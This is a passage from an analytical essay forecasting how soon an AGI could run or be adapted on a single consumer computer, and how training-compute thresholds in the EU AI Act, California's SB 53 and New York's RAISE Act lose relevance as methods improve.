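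Users also give it fairly easy work. Georgi Gerganov, who created a popular program for running models at home, said he used the previous version almost daily for small, mundane tasks (quoted in Willison, 2026). He ran it on his own machines, including one with an RTX 5090.

### The lag of open-weight models

The public can run only open-weight models at home, so their lag behind closed models matters too. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026, the best open-weight models of any size were on average four months behind the best closed ones, up from three months in its previous study. This estimate treats an open model as caught up when it isn't significantly worse. If it must score higher, the lag is six months. Epoch AI thinks both figures may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and closed laboratories don't always release their best models.

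The lag is longer in some fields. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates it at 4 to 7 months for hacking skills, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives 6 to 7 months on cyber tasks in October 2026 and about 7 months on a furniture assembly test. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the best cyber skills of any open-weight model at its release in June but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

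Most of these leading open-weight models are far too large to run on a gaming graphics card. A company that had built an AGI could shrink it privately before anyone else had a comparable large model. The public would have to wait until somebody released one.

### How small models improve

Developers improve small models in four main ways, and each has a different limit.

Distillation, which trains a small model on a larger model's answers, gives the quickest gains. In September 2024, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B scored 26 on the Artificial Analysis index, according to Epoch AI's data. Four months later, DeepSeek released a version of the same size, trained on the answers of its large reasoning model R1, that scored 41. Some of that gain came from the new version reasoning at length before answering. Distillation can't produce the first AGI, but it is well suited to shrinking one.

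Quantization cuts the memory a model needs without changing its number of parameters. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (Knoop and Holtmann, 2026) tested four open-weight models on gaming cards and found that a 4-bit format lowered quality by only 2 to 4% and made output 1.6 times as fast as with 16-bit numbers. But quantization could shrink an AGI already stored at 4 bits by at most another factor of four.

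Sparse activation, as in a mixture of experts, reduces arithmetic and memory traffic for each token but not the space the model takes up. Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, describes a model with 125 billion parameters, only 6 billion of them active. It should run quickly, but the smallest version he tried is a 72.5 GB file. On a card with little memory, the total number of parameters matters most, and Epoch AI notes that sparse models do worse than ordinary ones with the same total, though better than ordinary ones with the same number of active parameters.

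Alibaba claims that Qwen3.6-27B beats its earlier 397-billion-parameter model on all major coding benchmarks (Willison, 2026). The new model is a 55.6 GB download, or 16.8 GB when quantized, compared with 807 GB for the older one. But it needs more computation per token, because it uses all 27 billion of its parameters for each token, while the older model used only 17 billion.

The last method is to use more training text per parameter. Epoch AI found that the ratio of training data to active parameters in open-weight models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, and that recent models are trained on about 20 times as much data as the Chinchilla rule recommends. If the training recipe is fixed, this method can shrink a model only so far, and the limit is uncertain. With the constants from the 2024 replication, the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues implies that a model of Chinchilla's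 quality could shrink less than eightfold, no matter how much text it was trained on. With the original constants, the limit is about 24-fold.

### The densing law

In *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024), Xiao and colleagues combined all these gains into one measure, capability density, which means ability per parameter. To calculate a model's density, they estimate how many parameters a model from a fixed reference family would need to get the same test results, then divide that by the model's actual parameter count. If a model with 5 billion parameters does as well as a reference model with 20 billion, its density is 4.

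Researchers have found that the density of the best models, meaning their capability per parameter, grows exponentially. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts the doubling time on reasoning benchmarks at about 3.5 months, so the number of parameters needed for a fixed result falls almost 11-fold a year. At that rate, a 40-billion-parameter model would match a 440-billion-parameter one from a year earlier.

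Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can measure a model's absolute ability, so they compare models on widely used benchmarks. This means benchmark tuning and longer reasoning can make progress look faster than it is, as with the catch-up rates in training compute. They expect the law to hold for a considerable period because language models have great potential, but that is weak support for the forecast.

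### What doesn't shrink

Factual knowledge seems to be an exception to the densing law. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* tested 100 open-weight models, released between September 2023 and June 2026, on factual questions. Accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. If the law applied to facts, models of a fixed size would have gained about 15 points each year. They gained 1.6 points a year, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. On this test, a model with 50 times fewer parameters scores about 25 points lower, whenever it was released.

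A small AGI could look up facts, since a disk that holds a terabyte of text is cheap. This works well for a date or the dose of a drug, but less well when it is hard to know what to look for. For example, a doctor has to think of a rare disease before searching for it.

Memory bandwidth limits how fast a model can generate text. An RTX 5090 reads at most 1.8 TB per second from its memory. A model with 40 billion parameters takes up about 21.6 GB at 0.54 bytes per parameter, and the card has to read all of it for every token, so it can generate at most 83 tokens per second for one user. That is faster than a person writes, but a model that reasons for 20,000 tokens before it answers would take at least four minutes to begin its answer.

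Long histories also take up memory. Epoch AI calculated that raising the output from 8,000 to 20,000 tokens would increase the cache from about 6.6 to 15 GiB, leaving room for only about 25 billion parameters on an RTX 5090. Newer models need far less memory for each token. Quesma quotes a user who ran Qwen3.6 on this card with a history of 123,000 tokens, using about 28 GB and writing 50 tokens a second. If this was the 27-billion-parameter version stored at about 6.5 bits per parameter, the parameters took up 22 GB, leaving about 50 kilobytes for each token of history. That is about a seventeenth of what Epoch AI assumed, though the user also compressed the cache, which may have made the model less accurate. Knoop and Holtmann still recommend high-end cards for answering questions about long documents quickly.

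Tasks that take many hours may be the hardest for a small model, because errors compound. If a large model gets 99.9% of steps right and a small one 99.5%, hardly anyone would notice the difference on a test of single steps. On a task of 500 steps where any mistake means failure, the large model succeeds 61% of the time and the small one 8%. An agent that can notice and correct its mistakes would do better, but the small model would still make five times as many mistakes as the large one.

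AISI's results are consistent with this, though they concern large open-weight models. GLM-5.2 was four months behind the closed frontier on short hacking tasks. On a simulated 32-step attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the simulation result as weaker evidence because it had few simulations. It also couldn't tell whether the models stalled because they lacked a particular hacking skill or because they couldn't keep a long plan going.

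### Working out the delay

Suppose that the first AGI has 2 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each they take up 1 TB, and the target is a card with 32 GB, so the model must shrink by a factor of 31. That leaves no room for the cache or other software. With Epoch AI's limit of 40 billion parameters, the factor is 50. Then

delay = log₂(factor) × halving time

where the halving time is how long it takes for the number of parameters needed for the same ability to fall by half. Shrinking 31-fold takes 5.0 halvings, and shrinking 50-fold takes 5.6.

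As hardware improves, AGI could run on one computer sooner. Nvidia launched the RTX 4090 in October 2022 and the RTX 5090 in January 2025. Between the two launches, memory grew by 14% a year and bandwidth by about 30% a year.

The estimated time is longer if the small version of the AGI needs more tokens to reason. Suppose the original writes 50 tokens a second and the small version needs ten times as many tokens for the same work. To keep up, the small version has to write 500 tokens a second. On the current card, it can do that only if it reads at most 3.6 GB per token, which means about 6.7 billion parameters if all of them are active. The factor is then 300, or 8.2 halvings, and the limit becomes memory bandwidth instead of memory size.

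| Parameters needed halve every | Bare fit (31×) | With room for a cache (50×) | Same, with better cards | Better cards, ten times the tokens at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | 1.4 years | 1.6 years | 1.6 years | 2.2 years |
| 12 months | 5.0 years | 5.6 years | 4.8 years | 6.0 years |
| 24 months | 9.9 years | 11.3 years | 8.2 years | 9.4 years |

The halving time affects the estimate most. Increasing it from 3.5 months to two years adds more than six years in every column, while better cards and longer reasoning together change the result by less than two years in any row. The size of the first AGI has a smaller but nontrivial effect. If it had 20 trillion parameters, the estimates in the second column would rise by about a year in the top row, 3.3 years in the middle row and 6.6 years in the bottom row.

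The estimated wait is shorter if "one computer" can have more memory. Willison runs some of his models on a machine with 128 GB. Ignoring the cache, the AGI would have to shrink only eightfold to fit on that machine, which would take three halvings, or between ten months and six years.

The 3.5-month row is closest to what researchers have measured, but they measured it on benchmarks. Some of the gain came from longer reasoning, which the last column treats as a drawback, and facts hardly compress. For a system that has to do nearly all cognitive work, a halving time of about a year seems a safer central guess, which implies a delay of roughly five years. That delay could easily be too long, because AGI systems would presumably help with the research. If they doubled the pace of shrinking, the 4.8 years in the table would become 2.6.

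The delay could also be longer than the table allows. As Denain notes, a general agent may need some minimum number of parameters. The first AGI may also need several attempts at every step, each taking up memory and time. And the record of the past few years comes from a period when many companies gave their models away. A company that kept its AGI closed and stopped others from training on its outputs would slow down everyone who relies on distillation.

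### Chess on old computers

In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with special-purpose chess chips, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Michael Hippke later measured how well modern chess software would play on old machines. The forum post *The Colliding Exponentials of AI* reports his finding that a 1994 desktop PC running this software could have played at Deep Blue's level. So many people already owned good enough hardware three years before the match, but the software to use it this well had not been written.

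Ordinary computers caught up in practice within a decade. In 2006, Deep Fritz, running on a PC, beat world champion Vladimir Kramnik. Faster PCs and better programs both contributed, as in the forecast for AGI, and the nine-year gap falls within the range in the table.

The comparison fails partly because chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, and because programmers spent decades improving their programs at this one task. A commenter on *The Colliding Exponentials of AI* also argues that large speedups on a solved task are weak evidence about unsolved ones, because people can work backward from a solution they already have. This is a good objection to using such speedups to predict when the first AGI will arrive. It is a weaker objection to using them to estimate when an existing AGI could run on a small machine, since engineers would then have a solution to work back from. But that solution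 would cover thousands of occupations, and nobody has a test for all of them that is as clear as the result of a chess game.

Chess programs and language models also differ in how much memory they need. A chess program could fit on a PC from 1994 because it stores little beyond the rules and a way to judge positions, and makes up for this by searching many moves ahead. A language model's knowledge takes up gigabytes, and if the results on factual questions are right, better software won't shrink it much.

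Hippke's result also shows that the first system to succeed at a task can use far more compute than necessary. Deep Blue's designers used a supercomputer because they knew how to win with one, but a better program would have needed far less compute. If the same is true of AGI, someone who finds the better program first could run AGI without a data center.

### An AGI that starts small

In *Foom and Doom* (2025), Steven Byrnes argues that AGI will probably come from a new sort of AI that learns more like the human brain than like today's language models, and that it could need little compute from the start. If so, the first AGI, or a version soon after it, might already run on one computer.

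His main evidence is the brain. People learn new fields and invent things without first reading trillions of words, so there is a learning method that needs much less data than language models do. He has also estimated that 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, roughly what a gaming card can supply, is more than enough to match the brain. On this view, current models use so much compute because developers are using the wrong method, so the amount they use is a poor guide to what AGI requires.

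The brain is evidence that such a method is possible, but not that anyone will find it soon. Researchers have looked for brain-like learning methods for decades, while language models have kept improving and may reach AGI first. A program that needs little arithmetic may also still need a large machine. Jacob Cannell's objection that a brain-like program would need the memory bandwidth of about a hundred gaming cards applies here too.

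First versions also tend to be inefficient. According to *The Colliding Exponentials of AI*, AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero one year later with an eighth of the compute, and OpenAI cut the compute for its program that plays the video game Dota 2 fivefold in three months. Byrnes allowed about three years of engineering when he estimated that an AGI could run on a gaming PC. A new method might therefore start out in a data center too, if only because the companies that own data centers would quickly try it there.

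Byrnes can answer that even an inefficient first version of the right method might need less compute than a language model. Nobody can check this before the method exists, and past rates of efficiency gain don't help, because they describe improvements to methods people already have. A forecaster can at best give the scenario its own probability. For example, a forecaster might give 25% to this scenario and 25% to each of the three halving times, assuming better cards and no extra reasoning. The chance that AGI runs on one gaming card would then be 50% within two years of its arrival and 75% within five years. With 10% for Byrnes's scenario and 30% for each halving time, the chances would be 40% and 70%.

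### Training an AGI on one computer

Training a model on one computer is far harder than running a finished one. A gaming card that performs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in practice would do 3.2 × 10²¹ FLOP in a year, about a hundredth of the compute used to train GPT-3 in 2020. If training an AGI takes 10³⁰ FLOP with 2025 methods, the card would need about 300 million years.

Efficiency would have to improve by the same factor of 300 million for the card to finish in one year. That would take about 18 years at 3-fold a year, or about 42 years at 1.6-fold a year, the rate measured in several experiments on small training runs. The slower rate may be more relevant, because some of the best methods help much less in small training runs.

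Distillation reduces the compute needed for training, but not enough for one computer. Training a 40-billion-parameter student model on a trillion tokens takes 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, or 76 years on the card. The student also wouldn't fit in memory during training. It would need about 640 GB, because common methods use about 16 bytes per parameter to store the parameters, the planned changes to them, and a record of earlier changes.

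The owner of a finished model can still change its behavior by training an adapter, a set of extra parameters that is tiny compared with the whole model. Knoop and Holtmann served a model with three adapters, for customer support, technical writing and structured data, from a single gaming graphics card. So a person who couldn't train an AGI in a lifetime could download one and adapt it to a new purpose.

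Only Byrnes's scenario makes training feasible on one machine. If a brain-like AGI needed 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, his upper bound, the card would take twenty years to give it twenty years of human experience. If it needed only 10¹² FLOP/s, which he thinks is possible, the card would take about ten weeks. Cannell's estimate of around 1,000 cards is more than a hobbyist owns, but a small company could easily afford that many.

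## Judging how long a compute threshold or a compute lead lasts

Some laws use a training compute threshold to decide which models are powerful enough to regulate. As training methods improve, models as capable as the ones lawmakers had in mind begin to fall below the threshold. Better methods also help small developers catch up with large ones, though they help the large ones too.

### The thresholds in current law

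Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP counts as having "high impact capabilities", and therefore as posing systemic risk (European Commission, *Article 51*, text current as of July 2026). A provider can contest this by showing that its model's capabilities don't pose such a risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

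California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Some duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million a year. New York's RAISE Act uses the same 10²⁶ figure and takes effect on January 1, 2027 (IRMI, *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*).

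The largest Llama 3 model, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is above the European threshold and below the American ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training comes to 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6ND rule, so post-training that added just over 3% would take the model's total past the European threshold.

### How fast a threshold erodes

The table shows how long it takes before a tenth of the compute gives the same capability. Grok 4 took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and the table also shows how long after its release another developer could match it while staying under each threshold.

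| Yearly fall in compute | Years until a tenth is enough | Years until Grok 4's level takes under 10²⁶ FLOP | Years until it takes under 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 4.9 | 3.4 | 8.3 |
| 3× | 2.1 | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| 10× | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| 16× | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 |

The catch-up rate is the right one here because a regulator wants to know how soon other developers can repeat an existing capability. Scher's median estimate of that rate was 16-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold. Across that interval, the compute needed would take anywhere from five months to over three years to fall tenfold.

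*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and shows how much the choice of rate matters. Progress shared by the whole field cut the compute needed for a given score on MMLU-Pro 7.5-fold between the first and last parts of that period, or about 3.5-fold a year. But the smallest amount of compute any major developer used to reach one low score fell 50-fold in at most 26 months, or at least 6-fold a year.

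A compute lead sometimes disappears almost at once. GPT-5 matched Grok 4 a month later with around a fifth of the compute. It took about 10²⁶ FLOP to train, which is too close to the American threshold for outsiders to tell whether it is above or below.

### What a training count leaves out

The thresholds don't count inference compute. If choosing among 100 candidate solutions helped large models as much as it did in Davidson and colleagues' mathematics test, a model trained with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below all three thresholds, could solve such problems as well as one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. The extra compute per answer would be too much for most everyday uses, but perhaps not for an attacker who needs only one answer.

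Distillation is a bigger gap in these laws. New York's original law also covered models that a developer had spent at least $5 million distilling from a frontier model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amended law dropped that provision. California's definition doesn't mention the compute used to train a teacher model. Training a 40-billion-parameter student on a trillion tokens takes 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, about 400 times less than the American threshold. At $3 an hour for an H100, the chip time would cost about $500,000, so even the original New York rule could have missed it.

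Some specialized models need very little compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, according to Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. No practical compute threshold would cover similar tools, which they warn could help someone develop a biological weapon.

### Lowering the threshold or testing the model

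Lawmakers could lower the threshold as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability fell 10-fold each year, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have to drop to 10²³ FLOP after three years to keep up. A training run of that size costs about $200,000, so the law would then cover many universities and small companies. It would also cover developers with poor methods, whose models might be far weaker than the ones the law is meant for.

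The review clauses in current laws may push the threshold up instead. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend its thresholds when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", and mentions algorithmic improvements as a reason. But the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes the aim as continuing to single out the most advanced models. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definition so that it applies to models at the frontier. If frontier models take more compute every year, both aims require raising the threshold, even though covering models at a fixed level of danger would require lowering it. California's legislature found that models behind the frontier may pose a catastrophic risk in the future, and that this may require another law.

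Testing capabilities avoids having to choose whether to raise or lower a compute threshold. A good test also detects gains from distillation and long reasoning, which a compute count misses. But nobody can test a model before it exists, developers can tune their models to known tests, and a regulator can't thoroughly test every released model.

Compute is still useful for deciding which models to test first. California's law directs its reviewers to prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training begins, and that outsiders can verify. Compute does well on the first two criteria. Similarly, according to the AI Act's recitals, training takes considerable planning, so providers should know in advance that they will cross the threshold (discussed in Pinsent Masons' analysis of the Act). Outside estimates of compute are rough, so verification is harder unless the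 regulator can inspect the developer's records.

Pilz and colleagues expect the developers who spend most on compute to be the first to encounter most new dangerous capabilities. Using a compute threshold to oversee those developers therefore addresses the most severe risks, "at least for a time". Until smaller developers catch up, defenders can prepare, for example by finding and repairing software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues doubt that this would work as well in biotechnology, where a somewhat weaker model might design a toxic agent that a better one can't find a cure for.

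### Two effects of cheaper training

Pilz and colleagues combine better algorithms and cheaper chips into one measure, the performance a developer gets for each dollar of training compute. When this measure improves, more developers can afford a given level of performance, which they call the access effect. Each developer can also reach a higher level with the same budget, which they call the performance effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A developer with $1,000 in 2021 could also train a better classifier than one with $1,000 in 2017.

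Suppose a new capability costs $1 billion to train and the cost falls 3.9-fold a year. A company with $10 million can afford it after 3.4 years, and a person with $10,000 can after 8.4 years. But by the time the company catches up, $1 billion buys 100 times as much effective compute as it did at the start, so the largest developer will have moved to more capable models. Large developers have also increased their budgets. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million.

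The lead from a bigger compute budget can shrink if performance hits a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and bigger budgets have improved accuracy little since. But in direct competition, such as automated trading, even a tiny advantage may be worth a great deal.

### Diminishing returns and "meek" models

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the gap can shrink even without an obvious ceiling, because each further multiplication of compute lowers the loss by less. They compare a leader whose spending grows 3.57-fold a year with a "meek" developer who always spends $1,000. Both start with $1,000, which buys about 10²⁰ FLOP, and both benefit from chips that improve 1.4-fold a year and methods that improve 2.8-fold. The gap in loss after t years is

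gap = A × (3.9ᵗ × C₀)^(−α) − A × (14ᵗ × C₀)^(−α)

where C₀ is the starting compute, A is 1,070 and α is 0.155. The meek developer's effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year (1.4 × 2.8) and the leader's 14-fold. The last column, which uses their formula for an ideal observer, gives the amount of human text needed to tell which model predicts it better, with a 5% chance of error.

| Years | Leader's compute advantage | Gap in loss | Tokens an ideal observer needs |
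|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6× | 0.12 | 22 |
| 3.3 | 70× | 0.20 (the peak) | 13 |
| 10 | 340,000× | 0.09 | 30 |
| 20 | 110 billion× | 0.01 | 220 |

The timing depends heavily on the scaling law. With the older exponent from Kaplan and colleagues, the peak comes after nine or ten years. The last row couldn't happen in practice, because the leader would have to spend over $100 trillion on one training run. But slower growth in the leader's spending would only help the meek developer catch up.

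A small gap in loss may still matter. In the worked example for the Direct Approach, a model's loss must be within 0.0055 per token of the irreducible loss for it to write a convincing scientific paper. After 20 years, the meek model's loss would still be 0.012 above the irreducible loss, while the leader's would be well within the limit.

Gundlach and colleagues found mixed evidence in released models. The best models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens were getting closer to the best models overall. When they compared models by number of parameters, a rough substitute for training compute, the gap seemed to stay constant or grow. Their argument assumes a fixed body of human text that every model gradually learns to predict, so they say it may fail for models that learn from reinforcement learning or their own synthetic data.

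### Why the answer depends on the metric

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same MIT group, examines which measures of performance converge in this way. It keeps the assumption that both developers benefit from the same improvements in chips and methods while only the leader's spending grows. If a score has an upper limit, such as 100% on a test, the gap eventually closes because both developers approach that limit. If a score has no limit, the gap closes only if the score grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Going from 10²⁵ to 10⁵⁰ FLOP raises this double logarithm by only 0.7.

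Two measures of the same model can therefore give opposite answers. Suppose that a task consists of independent steps and any mistake ruins it.

| | Smaller developer | Leader | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps done correctly, early | 90% | 99% | 9 points |
| Steps done correctly, later | 99% | 99.99% | 1 point |
| Task length at 50% success, early | 7 steps | 69 steps | 62 steps |
| Task length at 50% success, later | 69 steps | 6,931 steps | 6,862 steps |

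Users who check a model's work after every step would soon stop noticing the difference between the leader's model and a follower's, but users who want to let a model work unsupervised for a month would find the leader's more and more valuable.

Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with METR's task lengths. At the growth rates they use, the fixed-budget developer progresses about 55% as fast as the leader. If the two start level, it would be four and a half years behind after ten years. If task length doubles every seven months, the leader's model would then manage tasks over 200 times as long. On tasks of a fixed length, such as one hour, the difference in success rates first grows and then disappears. They call these estimates stylized. Open-weight developers, who trail the frontier by a few months, don't provide a test of the estimates because their budgets have grown too.

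For dangerous capabilities, the relevant measure depends on the harm. Guiding a novice through the key steps of making a weapon may require only a fixed level of skill, which small developers would eventually reach. But the number of targets an attacker can hit at once has no such limit, and success against an active defender also depends on the defender's model. Similarly, export controls on chips would delay a rival's access to a capability that requires a fixed level of skill, but could preserve a lasting gap in a capability that has no limit.

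### When small developers don't get the same gains

Methods that work better at large scale give the leader an extra advantage. If a method's gain grows as the cube root of compute, a leader with 1,000 times the compute gets a further factor of 10. Fogelson and colleagues treat this as faster growth in the leader's spending. This doesn't change which metrics eventually converge, but it widens the gap in the meantime, and convergence may take longer than a regulator or a company can wait.

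Secrecy has a similar effect. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI described GPT-2's design and data in 2019 but published almost none of this information for GPT-4 in 2023. If small developers learned only enough of the leader's methods to gain 1.6-fold a year instead of 2.8-fold, a developer with a fixed budget would advance at about 32% of the leader's speed and be nearly seven years behind after ten years.

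Mertens and colleagues tried to measure the effect of such private advantages. They estimate that Microsoft used compute about 61 times as efficiently as small developers did, and that DeepSeek used it 2.3 times as efficiently. These figures don't isolate secret algorithms, because they also include the benefits of better data and of teacher models whose compute was not counted. Efficiency also varied within companies. After adjusting for release date, models near the top of a developer's range were about 41 times as efficient as those near the bottom.

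At the frontier, they attribute 80 to 90% of performance to compute, which suggests that a small developer with clever methods can't take the lead without far more chips. But they estimate that GPT-4.5, the best model they studied, used nearly 5,000 times as much compute as the best early model, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. If that was Llama 2, which Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens, GPT-4.5 took about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is eight times Epoch AI's estimate for the later Grok 4, and probably much too high. With a lower figure, compute would explain less of the improvement, and methods, including secret ones, would explain more.
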